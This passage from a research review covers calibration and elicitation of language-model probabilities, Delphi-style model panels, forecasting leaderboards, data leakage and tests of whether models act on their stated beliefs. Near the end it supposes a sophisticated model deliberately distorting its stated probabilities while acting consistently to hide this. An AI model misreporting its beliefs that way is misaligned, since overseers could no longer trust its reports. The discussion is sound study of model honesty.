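The last column is the share right plus the ECE. It equals the average stated confidence if the models were overconfident at every level, which is probably nearly true of the weaker ones. If so, step-by-step reasoning improved calibration almost entirely by making more answers right, while confidence stayed the same, and the game record lowered stated confidence by about four points. Among prompts with step-by-step reasoning, adding the record lowered ECE but slightly worsened AUROC, so it didn't help the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Stone and Opel likewise found that feedback improved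 people's calibration but not their discrimination.

A further comparison casts doubt on whether the scoring rule mattered. Fang and colleagues replaced the log score with a rule that pays *c* − 0.25 for a right answer and takes away the same amount for a wrong one. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it isn't. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

(2*p* − 1)(*c* − 0.25)

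which is highest at 99% confidence whenever *p* is above one half. A player who understood this rule would exaggerate constantly. Yet in tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, the two rules gave nearly the same calibration, with an average difference in ECE of only 0.011. The models probably responded to the record of confident mistakes and the "overconfident" label, not to the incentive.

Ten rounds of the game worked about as well as fifty. This also fits this explanation, since ten rounds are enough to show that a model is wildly overconfident. The gains were largest for the two models that started with the worst calibration. For o3-mini, the full method reduced ECE only from 0.101 to 0.087.

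A more direct test would be to tell the model to maximize its score under a rule that rewards exaggeration, such as a penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A model that acts on the incentive should state 100% when it is 60% sure. If it still states about 60%, any effect of putting a proper rule in a prompt probably comes from the mention of scoring, not from the formula.

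## Expert protocols run with language models as the experts

Elicitation protocols involve more than wording the question well, and researchers have begun to run whole protocols with language models in place of human experts.

### One model playing the expert

Early attempts used one model at a time. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and several open models questions from an earlier study, in which six psychologists had estimated the typical size of effects and correlations in their fields. The prompts told the model to play an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, and some mentioned SHELF. Changing the expert's subfield made no noticeable difference to the answers. For correlations, the models' distributions had little in common with the psychologists'.

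Selby and colleagues also asked language models for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, which they could check against weather records. They counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed before it predicted better than the language model. In many cases it needed only two, the fewest the calculation allowed.

An informal trial in the summer of 2025 followed SHELF more closely than a prompt that only mentions it. The trial put SHELF's questions for an individual expert to ten chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model used only a supplied dossier to estimate the length of the largest living giant squid and the fall in UK mortality if air pollution met World Health Organization guidelines. All ten gave coherent first answers, and their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. When the protocol asked them to check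 and revise their figures, about half of the models sometimes changed a number in a way that contradicted their own reasoning. The trial had no true values to compare with the estimates, so it tested whether models can follow the procedure but could not measure their accuracy.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, filled every role in a Delphi study with a language model, including the organizer's:

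1. The researchers write five personas. For cybersecurity questions these were a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each panellist receives the same evidence and separately writes an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. A mediator, also a model, summarizes the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
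4. The panellists read the summary and revise or confirm their estimates.
5. The researchers combine the final answers. They use the mean for simple estimates, the median for skewed quantities, and an equally weighted mixture when panellists give full distributions.

The method is meant for quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker would succeed against a certain kind of target. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested it on known quantities, the success rates of AI agents (models that can use tools) on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the hidden rate. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 and then Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points.

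| Benchmark | Correlation with the truth | Average error | ECE | Average error when guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 1.6, 2.8 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 4.1, 3.0 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 2.6, 2.2 | 16.7 |

Two of the three open models did about as well. The results are impressive, but the panel can see how agents closely related to the hidden one scored, which makes the task easier than it sounds. One panellist arrived at about 30% for GPT-4o by placing it between a Claude model that scored 38% and o3-mini, which scored 22.5%. On BountyBench, much of the correlation comes from knowing that agents patch flaws far more often than they find them. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

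When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the within-task correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The design of the test can produce a negative correlation even if the panel has no useful information. When the hidden score is high, the average of the visible scores is slightly lower, so a panel that guesses that average will guess low when the true score is high. Most of the accuracy returned once the panel was told which agents it was judging. That accuracy doesn't seem to have come from memorized scores, since the two models were off by 18.9 and 13.4 points on average when asked to recall the Cybench results with no other scores to go on.

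The low calibration errors also need careful interpretation. On BountyBench and Cybench, each success rate is based on only 40 tasks, so a perfectly calibrated panel could show an ECE of about four points by chance. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so chance would account for at most about 0.6 points, and its ECEs of 2.2 and 2.6 reflect a small but real miscalibration.

The panellists' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. They contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompt set no confidence level, so these rates have no exact target, but anyone who treated the ranges as limits would often have been wrong. Intervals from single prompts had the same weakness.

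The benchmark test also used a single round. Five personas answered without a mediator or a chance to revise, and the researchers averaged their answers. The good results therefore support averaging a few answers from a well-briefed model, but they are not evidence for the mediation and revision over several rounds that define a Delphi study.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz ran the two-round version on three published studies that had used human experts. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, two panels of cybersecurity specialists judged how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with the help of AI models of increasing ability. The human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of one human panel, and Opus 4.1's came within 12.8 points of the same one.

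The second study, by Barrett and colleagues, covered ten quantities in a ransomware scenario. The model panels stayed near the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. For example, with a baseline of 10 attackers, the human panel expected 30 once the most capable AI was available, GPT-5.1's panel expected 27, and Opus 4.1's expected 175. The third study, from 2019, estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels gave about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm, even though the models could have read the study in training.

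Agreement with experts is fairly weak evidence here because nobody knows the right answers. When two human panels are 17 points apart, a model that matches one will disagree with the other.

One question in the ransomware study shows how a Delphi round can make an estimate worse. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts took the question to be about the average payment. In each model panel, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The mediator for Opus 4.1's panel then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. That expert, the only one on the panel who had read the question as the humans did, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1's panel kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably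 mixing up two quantities. Discussion had not corrected the misreading, but after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

Personas also added little of the diversity that a panel is supposed to have. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points, so panellists on the same model nearly agreed while the two models still differed. The narrow final spread is a misleading sign of certainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

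### Whether discussion helps

Testing whether discussion improves accuracy requires questions with known answers and the same panel's answers from before it talked. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 settled yes-or-no forecasting questions, all published after the models' training data ended. Groups of three gave separate forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. Each group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the table shows its log penalty (lower is better).

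| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split between members | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Split between members | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups of copies got slightly worse, if anything. The evidence for the improvement is weak because its p-value of 0.017 was the lowest of four. The comparison between shared and split information isn't very informative either. The background notes didn't significantly improve forecasts even before discussion, so members had little of value to pass on.

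Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern in a wider range of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite counted disks in a jar from photographs, judged whether a conference had accepted a paper, rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, and forecast World Cup football. They discussed each question in a simulated chat room, in messages of about seven words, until they agreed. In all four tasks the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the group's opening answers. Pooled group answers beat pooled separate forecasts in 31 of 44 football questions, and in 19 of the 25 cases in which the agent was actually misbehaving.

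Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of copies of the same model only on the disks and the papers. As expected from the human research, none of the three models gained significantly from discussion among its copies on either task.

But mixed groups might gain from discussion because it gives their best member more influence, rather than because their members know different things. A plain average gives that member a third of the weight, and discussion may give it more. Groups of copies can't gain this way, because no member is better than the others. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since the best single model was more accurate than the mixed group's consensus in three of the four tasks. Neither study compared discussion with a weighted average, which would help to separate the two explanations.

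Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, got copies of one model to benefit from discussion by giving them different things to read. For each of 375 questions from a prediction market, they collected up to 30 documents. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all received the most relevant half, and each also received a private share of the rest. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons. The Brier score was 0.178, 12 to 18% better than the strongest alternatives. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy read the same documents. Schneider and Schramm's copies gained nothing from split information, probably because the information wasn't very useful.

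### Why correlated panellists add little

The reason that copies make a poor panel is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each of *N* panellists makes errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging adds up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and divides the total by *N*², so the variance of the average is

[*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ] ÷ *N*² = ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*

Adding panellists shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρ. The average of *N* panellists has the same variance as the average of *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent panellists.

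Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured these correlations using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions. The correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between two from different models. The table shows a panel's typical (root-mean-square) error, calculated from the formula with those figures, as a fraction of one panellist's.

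| Correlation between errors | Panel of 5 | Panel of 30 | Unlimited panel | Independent panellists that 30 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.591 (different models) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 (same model) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The actual gain was even smaller. Teams of 30 copies reduced a single copy's average absolute error (with the largest misses capped) by 1.7%. The copies answered separately, so they weren't influencing each other. But if a model's answers to a question scatter around a figure ten times too high, the average of thirty answers will also be very close to that figure.

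Three rounds of debate between the copies cut the spread within a team by 93% but left this shared error almost unchanged. Revising without seeing the other answers helped just as much as debate. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These were fairly small models with their reasoning modes turned off, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest models.

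*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) found that paraphrasing a question made a single model's errors almost no more independent. Models estimated the effect of each of several features on an outcome, such as how much a house's size affects its price. A statistician can use these estimates as a starting point when data are scarce. Errors had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated answers and 0.92 to 0.99 across paraphrases. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and averaging 60 answers from 20 paraphrases didn't correct the estimates either. Both of those tests used the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but Claude Opus 4.7 made much the same errors, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the two models.

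On real data, much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give each feature's overall association with the outcome, while Zou and Liu wanted its effect with the other features held fixed. Larger houses have more bathrooms, for example, so the overall association of size with price includes some of the effect of bathrooms. Averaging a panel's answers doesn't remove a misreading that all its members share, as the ransom question also showed.

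Treating such answers as independent makes the uncertainty interval around their average much too narrow. Suppose 20 answers each have a standard error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Their average has a standard error of 0.98, but someone who assumes independence will calculate 1 ÷ √20, or 0.22. If the errors follow a bell curve, the resulting "95%" interval contains the truth only about 35% of the time. Collecting more answers narrows the interval further, so it contains the truth even less often.

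The same problem affects votes on questions with right and wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A panel of the best models may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

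### Weighting models by seed questions

If panellists differ in quality and a plain average is often worse than the best of them, it makes sense to weight them. One can't pick the best model in advance, because the ranking can change with the task. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study, Gemini was the best of the three models at counting disks and forecasting football but the worst at spotting misbehaving agents. Seed questions could show which model to trust on each subject.

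In the trial in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, each model gave a probability for every option in a set of multiple-choice questions. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds, and the rest tested the combined forecast. Each model's weight was proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on the seed questions (the exponential of its average log score), rather than to Cooke's product of accuracy and information. A model that gave the right answer 80% on one seed question and 20% on another would have a geometric mean of √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4.

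These results are for MMLU-Pro, the harder of two question sets. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all the options.

| Panel | Method | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | Best single model | 87.8% | 0.233 |
| | Equal weights | 86.0% | 0.225 |
| | Seed-question weights | 88.0% | 0.201 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | Best single model | 88.0% | 0.231 |
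| | Equal weights | 83.8% | 0.277 |
| | Seed-question weights | 87.8% | 0.231 |

Weighting clearly beat a plain average, especially in the mixed panel, where it made up for the weaker members. It did better than the best single model in one panel and about as well in the other. Weighting did not improve calibration. In the three-model panel, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.114 with the weights and 0.111 without them. With human experts, too, the advantage of performance weights came from something other than better calibration.

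The mixed panel got 85.9% of the answers right with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty. With only five, giving each model one weight for all subjects worked slightly better (86.5%). Both question sets are public, so the seeds may partly have tested what the models had memorized.

Cooke's own formula would work poorly for models because they can answer so many seed questions, and with enough questions any imperfectly calibrated model would score close to zero. The better of the two experts in the earlier worked example scored a respectable 0.62 on 20 questions, with four true values outside the 90% intervals. A model with the same proportions of hits and misses on 2,000 questions would score less than 10⁻³⁷. An analyst would have to limit the number of seed questions or, as in this trial, use a different score.

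Even with 20 questions, the classical model can come close to choosing a single expert. In Calleo's simulations with eight experts and related seed questions, the optimized weighting gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. Such a result would largely defeat an attempt to draw on several models.

Almost no one has tried weighting models' numerical estimates and intervals by performance on seed questions, which is the use Cooke designed his method for. The practice questions that SHELF gives its experts and IDEA's search for opposing reasons are also almost untried with models. The most useful missing experiment is probably a full Delphi study on questions with known answers. It would use different models, include the mediator and the second round, and compare the final estimates with a seed-weighted average of the first-round ones.

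## Track records on questions about the future

Many of the tests described so far used questions that already had answers, so a model may have remembered some of those answers. Nobody knows next month's inflation rate yet, so a model asked about it has to make a judgment. Researchers can later score its forecast against the actual rate, which the model can't influence. Weather forecasters built their reputation for calibration on the same kind of test.

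### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test made up only of questions about events that haven't happened yet. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. They gave 200 of these to members of the public and to superforecasters, expert forecasters whose name comes from the Good Judgment Project's elite teams.

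Half the questions in each current round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a market price or a crowd's combined forecast already gives a probability.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index from 0 to 100, on which higher is better:

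Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50.

Comparing raw scores would be unfair, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and newer models have answered different ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, an analyst writing as Dominus (2026) reconstructed the method for market questions from the public code and data. The method treats a question as hard if the market did badly on it. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had been settled by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average score over all its questions, 0.0769, to get 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

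The last step makes the index hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market, which lowered everyone's index.

### Standings in 2026

In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. A year later it ranked 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, although the superforecasters still led. These are the main comparisons with experts since then:

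| Results | Measure | AI | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ForecastBench, Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4.5: 0.101 | Superforecasters: 0.081 |
| 6 July 2026 | ForecastBench, overall index | Foresight-v3, in fourth place: 67.7 | Superforecasters: 69.3 |
| 11 August 2026 | ForecastBench, market index | Cassi: 76.6 | Superforecasters: 75.6 |
| Spring 2026 | Metaculus, team score against the experts | Ten top bots: −1.25 | Ten professionals: 0 |
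| Summer 2026 | Metaculus, team score against the experts | Ten top bots: −0.26 | Ten professionals: 0 |

Lightning Rod, which makes Foresight-v3, published the overall July figures in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked Cassi first among the AI systems. In tests for a difference from the superforecasters, Cassi had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These differences are not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

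Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

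Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team lost clearly, with a score of −20.03. By spring 2026 its score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The newest results, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, put it at −0.26 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

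Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on 20 August 2026, with two more bots in fourth and fifth place. In September, Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the seasonal Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

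Most of the high scores belong to systems that use several models. Cassi, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to turn them into a final figure. Metaculus also enters simpler bots, each with a single model, a fixed prompt and a news summary. In spring 2026 none of these reached the top ten, and the best one used GPT-5.1. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary chat models are about six months behind the specialized systems. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability is therefore using a less accurate forecaster than the leaderboard's winner.

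### How much comes from the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model can score quite well by repeating that probability. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities in its prompts.

Dominus calculated that someone who submitted every displayed price unchanged would have a market index of 70.9. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. On average, then, the models' changes to the price made the forecasts worse.

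Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is slightly more accurate than the price in the prompt. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few entries would look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price when tested on their own (p = 0.004 and 0.017), which is arguably justified because others had singled them out before this analysis.

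Superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasons, so copying isn't a failing unique to models. But a good score means less when the forecast was copied. A copied price may be well calibrated, but it gives the user no information beyond what the market had already made public, and copying won't help with a question that has no market.

### Calibration in a single score

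Both leaderboards rank forecasters by scores that mix calibration with discrimination. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why a separate calibration figure would also need careful reading. Suppose 100 cardinals could become pope, with one question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others.

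The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred of the 1% forecasts came true. The second looks miscalibrated because one of the five 10% forecasts, or 20%, came true. But the second has a higher AUROC (0.98 against 0.5) and a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

The apparent miscalibration comes mostly from counting 100 questions about the same election as 100 independent results. One election isn't enough to tell whether front-runners like these win 10% or 20% of the time.

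### Few outcomes, and slow ones

The same difficulty affects ordinary forecasting questions. A single presidential election can settle dozens of questions about tariffs, student loans and court appointments. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for correlated panellists in the previous section implies that 1,000 questions carry as much information as about 20 independent ones, and adding more from the same months barely helps. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, which also makes it harder to top the rankings with one lucky bet on an election.

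Even without correlation between questions, the samples are small for the differences being measured. With 99 questions, Metaculus's spring interval extended about 3.6 points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take roughly 1,300 independent questions.

Outcomes also arrive slowly, and developers have usually replaced a model by the time it has a long record. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and two years later only 57 had been settled. Early results can mislead. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that only one was still above them by April, as more questions were settled.

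Forecasters may not have good records on the questions people most want answered. Alexander describes a test from about a year earlier in which models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. The record on AI progress is also poor. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and it did. One such miss is consistent with good calibration, but Alexander says human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

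### Leaks from the future

Researchers often use backtesting to avoid waiting for outcomes. They give a model only information from before some past date and ask about events that have happened since. The results are immediate, but information from after that date can still reach the model in several ways.

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question as a test in 2025 because the answer is known. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer could only be known in 2025 if it was no. A model that has the date of the test can therefore infer the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for this kind of reason.

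Search engines can also leak information from after a cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January–September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A search for Wuhan limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about its virology institute, which became widely discussed only during the pandemic. Removing misdated pages wouldn't fix the second problem, because the ranking reflects what people later found important.

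A model's stated training cutoff doesn't reliably exclude later information either. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff, and when asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, its answer was that it had no record of one. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. It could have inferred the date from earlier news reports, so this doesn't prove that later data leaked into its training.

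Several papers in 2024 reported that models matched human forecasters, some based on backtests. Paleka and colleagues show that those results are hard to trust, though not that any of them were wrong. The live results from 2026 are much better evidence, because a search engine can't return articles about events that haven't happened yet.

### Catching contradictions before the outcome

One can also test forecasts without waiting at all, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

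- 50% that a certain party wins the next election
- 60% that taxes fall if it wins
- 40% that it wins and taxes fall

The third figure should be 50% × 60%, or 30%. If the model will bet at the odds its probabilities imply, a bettor can make money from the mistake whatever happens. The bettor makes three bets with the model:

| Bettor's profit | Party wins, taxes fall | Party wins, taxes don't fall | Party loses |
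|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for $40 a ticket paying $100 if the party wins and taxes fall | −$60 | +$40 | +$40 |
| Buys for $60 a ticket paying $100 if taxes fall, with a refund if the party loses | +$40 | −$60 | $0 |
| Buys for $30 a ticket paying $60 if the party wins | +$30 | +$30 | −$30 |
| Total | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

Each bet is priced fairly according to the model's own probabilities, but taken together the bets lose the model $10 whatever happens. The size of this guaranteed loss also measures how badly the probabilities conflict.

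*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses losses of this kind as a score. Models that did better on checks involving conditional probabilities, like the one above, tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Such checks could therefore indicate which forecaster is better, even on questions that won't be settled for decades.

These checks can't replace scoring forecasts against outcomes, however. If the model lowered its third figure to 30%, the bettor's guaranteed profit would disappear, but the party's real chance of winning might still be 10%. Consistency may also correlate with accuracy because more capable models are better at both. In that case, training a model to pass the checks could make its forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate.

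### Training on events that have happened

Settled questions can also be used to train a model. The model reads about a situation, gives a probability, and receives a reward based on what happened. The negative Brier score works as the reward without an extra point for correctness, because the model can't influence the outcomes it forecasts, such as whether inflation rises.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100,000 yes-or-no questions about past events, 10,000 of them real and 90,000 synthetic. Each question came with news articles published before the forecast date. Their best system combined seven runs and had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger models of the time. In simulated betting on Polymarket, it made $52, a return of 10%.

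The score of 0.190 isn't comparable with the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench, because the questions differ. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement was in calibration, since a model can lower its Brier score by making its overconfident forecasts less extreme, without getting better at telling which events will happen. The profit is some evidence that the forecasts contained information the market lacked, though the profit was simulated on past questions.

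Training on past events can also leak answers, as Paleka and colleagues explain. If a model first learns who won an election, it can easily "predict" who won the winning party's primary a few months earlier. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then always knows what happened just before each question, so it practices forecasting only the near future.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) gives the forecaster only text from before the forecast date. A separate program with access to later information determines what happened, and the forecaster's reward is the log score.

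*FutureWorld* (2026) uses live questions instead. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and its reward is the negative Brier score once the outcome is known. A reply without a valid probability earns −1, the same as being certain and wrong, so the model can't gain by declining to answer. The researchers trained the model for eight consecutive days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Brier scores improved, and forecasts were more often on the right side of 50%. The second result suggests that the model learned more than just to make its forecasts less extreme, since moving every forecast part of the way towards 50% wouldn't change which side any of them were on. But daily training depends on questions that are settled quickly, so it gives the model little practice at forecasting events years away.

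## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, like the rain forecasts in the made-up city, even if the model bases its decisions on something else. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show that a model relies on its forecasts. This matters to a hospital that uses a model both to estimate risks and to recommend treatment, because a doctor who has checked the risk estimate can't assume that the recommendation follows from it.

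Some researchers test for this kind of sincerity by comparing a model's stated probabilities with its decisions, and others by examining the model's internal activity.

### Two conditions that don't depend on preferences

Actions depend on preferences as well as beliefs. A doctor who orders a scan at a 5% risk, for example, may sincerely believe the 5% but dread missing a tumour. Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions for judging whether actions fit a probability, whatever the decision maker prefers. They assume only that the decision maker is roughly rational, with some room for random slips, and that it cares only about its action and the true outcome.

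The first condition is that knowing the model's action should not improve our prediction of the truth once we know its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 20% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 150. If 25 of the diagnosed patients and 15 of the cleared ones turn out to be ill, that makes 40 out of 200, so the 20% is calibrated. But half of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with a tenth of the cleared ones, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

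The second condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's actions should shift steadily towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. A model that acted at random would meet the first condition, since random actions reveal nothing, so the second is needed to rule it out.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on the medical datasets and models they had used to compare prompts with and without an announced score. Two of the four tasks were to diagnose heart disease from electrocardiograms and diabetes from patient records. The other two used probability models that a specialist had built for children with a fever and for children who won't stop crying. The language models (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) gave a probability in one conversation, and in another they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

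All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of these failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together. Including the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models. They call the strongest models' failures small, which is true on average but not on every task. For heart disease, the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

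Recalibrating the stated numbers didn't make any of the 16 pairings pass. The example above suggests why. Recalibration can replace 20% with another figure, but all 200 patients would still have the same figure, so it can't separate those the model diagnosed from those it cleared.

Models did better on the second test. Their actions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine pairings, and the results in six more were compatible with a shift in that direction, with some stretches where actions didn't change. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

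A sincere model could still fail the first test. Models favour round numbers, and one that states 20% for both 17% and 23% but acts on the more exact figures would fail. Random variation between the two conversations could also make a sincere model fail. Yamin and colleagues say their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting either, because a sophisticated enough model could distort its probability and then act as if it believed the distorted figure.

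They also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. The chance of disease a model gives for a patient should equal the average of the chances it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each possible value of that fact is. Models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Checking forecasts for contradictions therefore can't replace comparing them with decisions.

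### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* deals with random variation by asking about each case in 16 ways. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to work out who the werewolf is) and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. The decision prompts included equivalent versions of the same choice. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability is above 33%, that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can bet at 2:1 odds.

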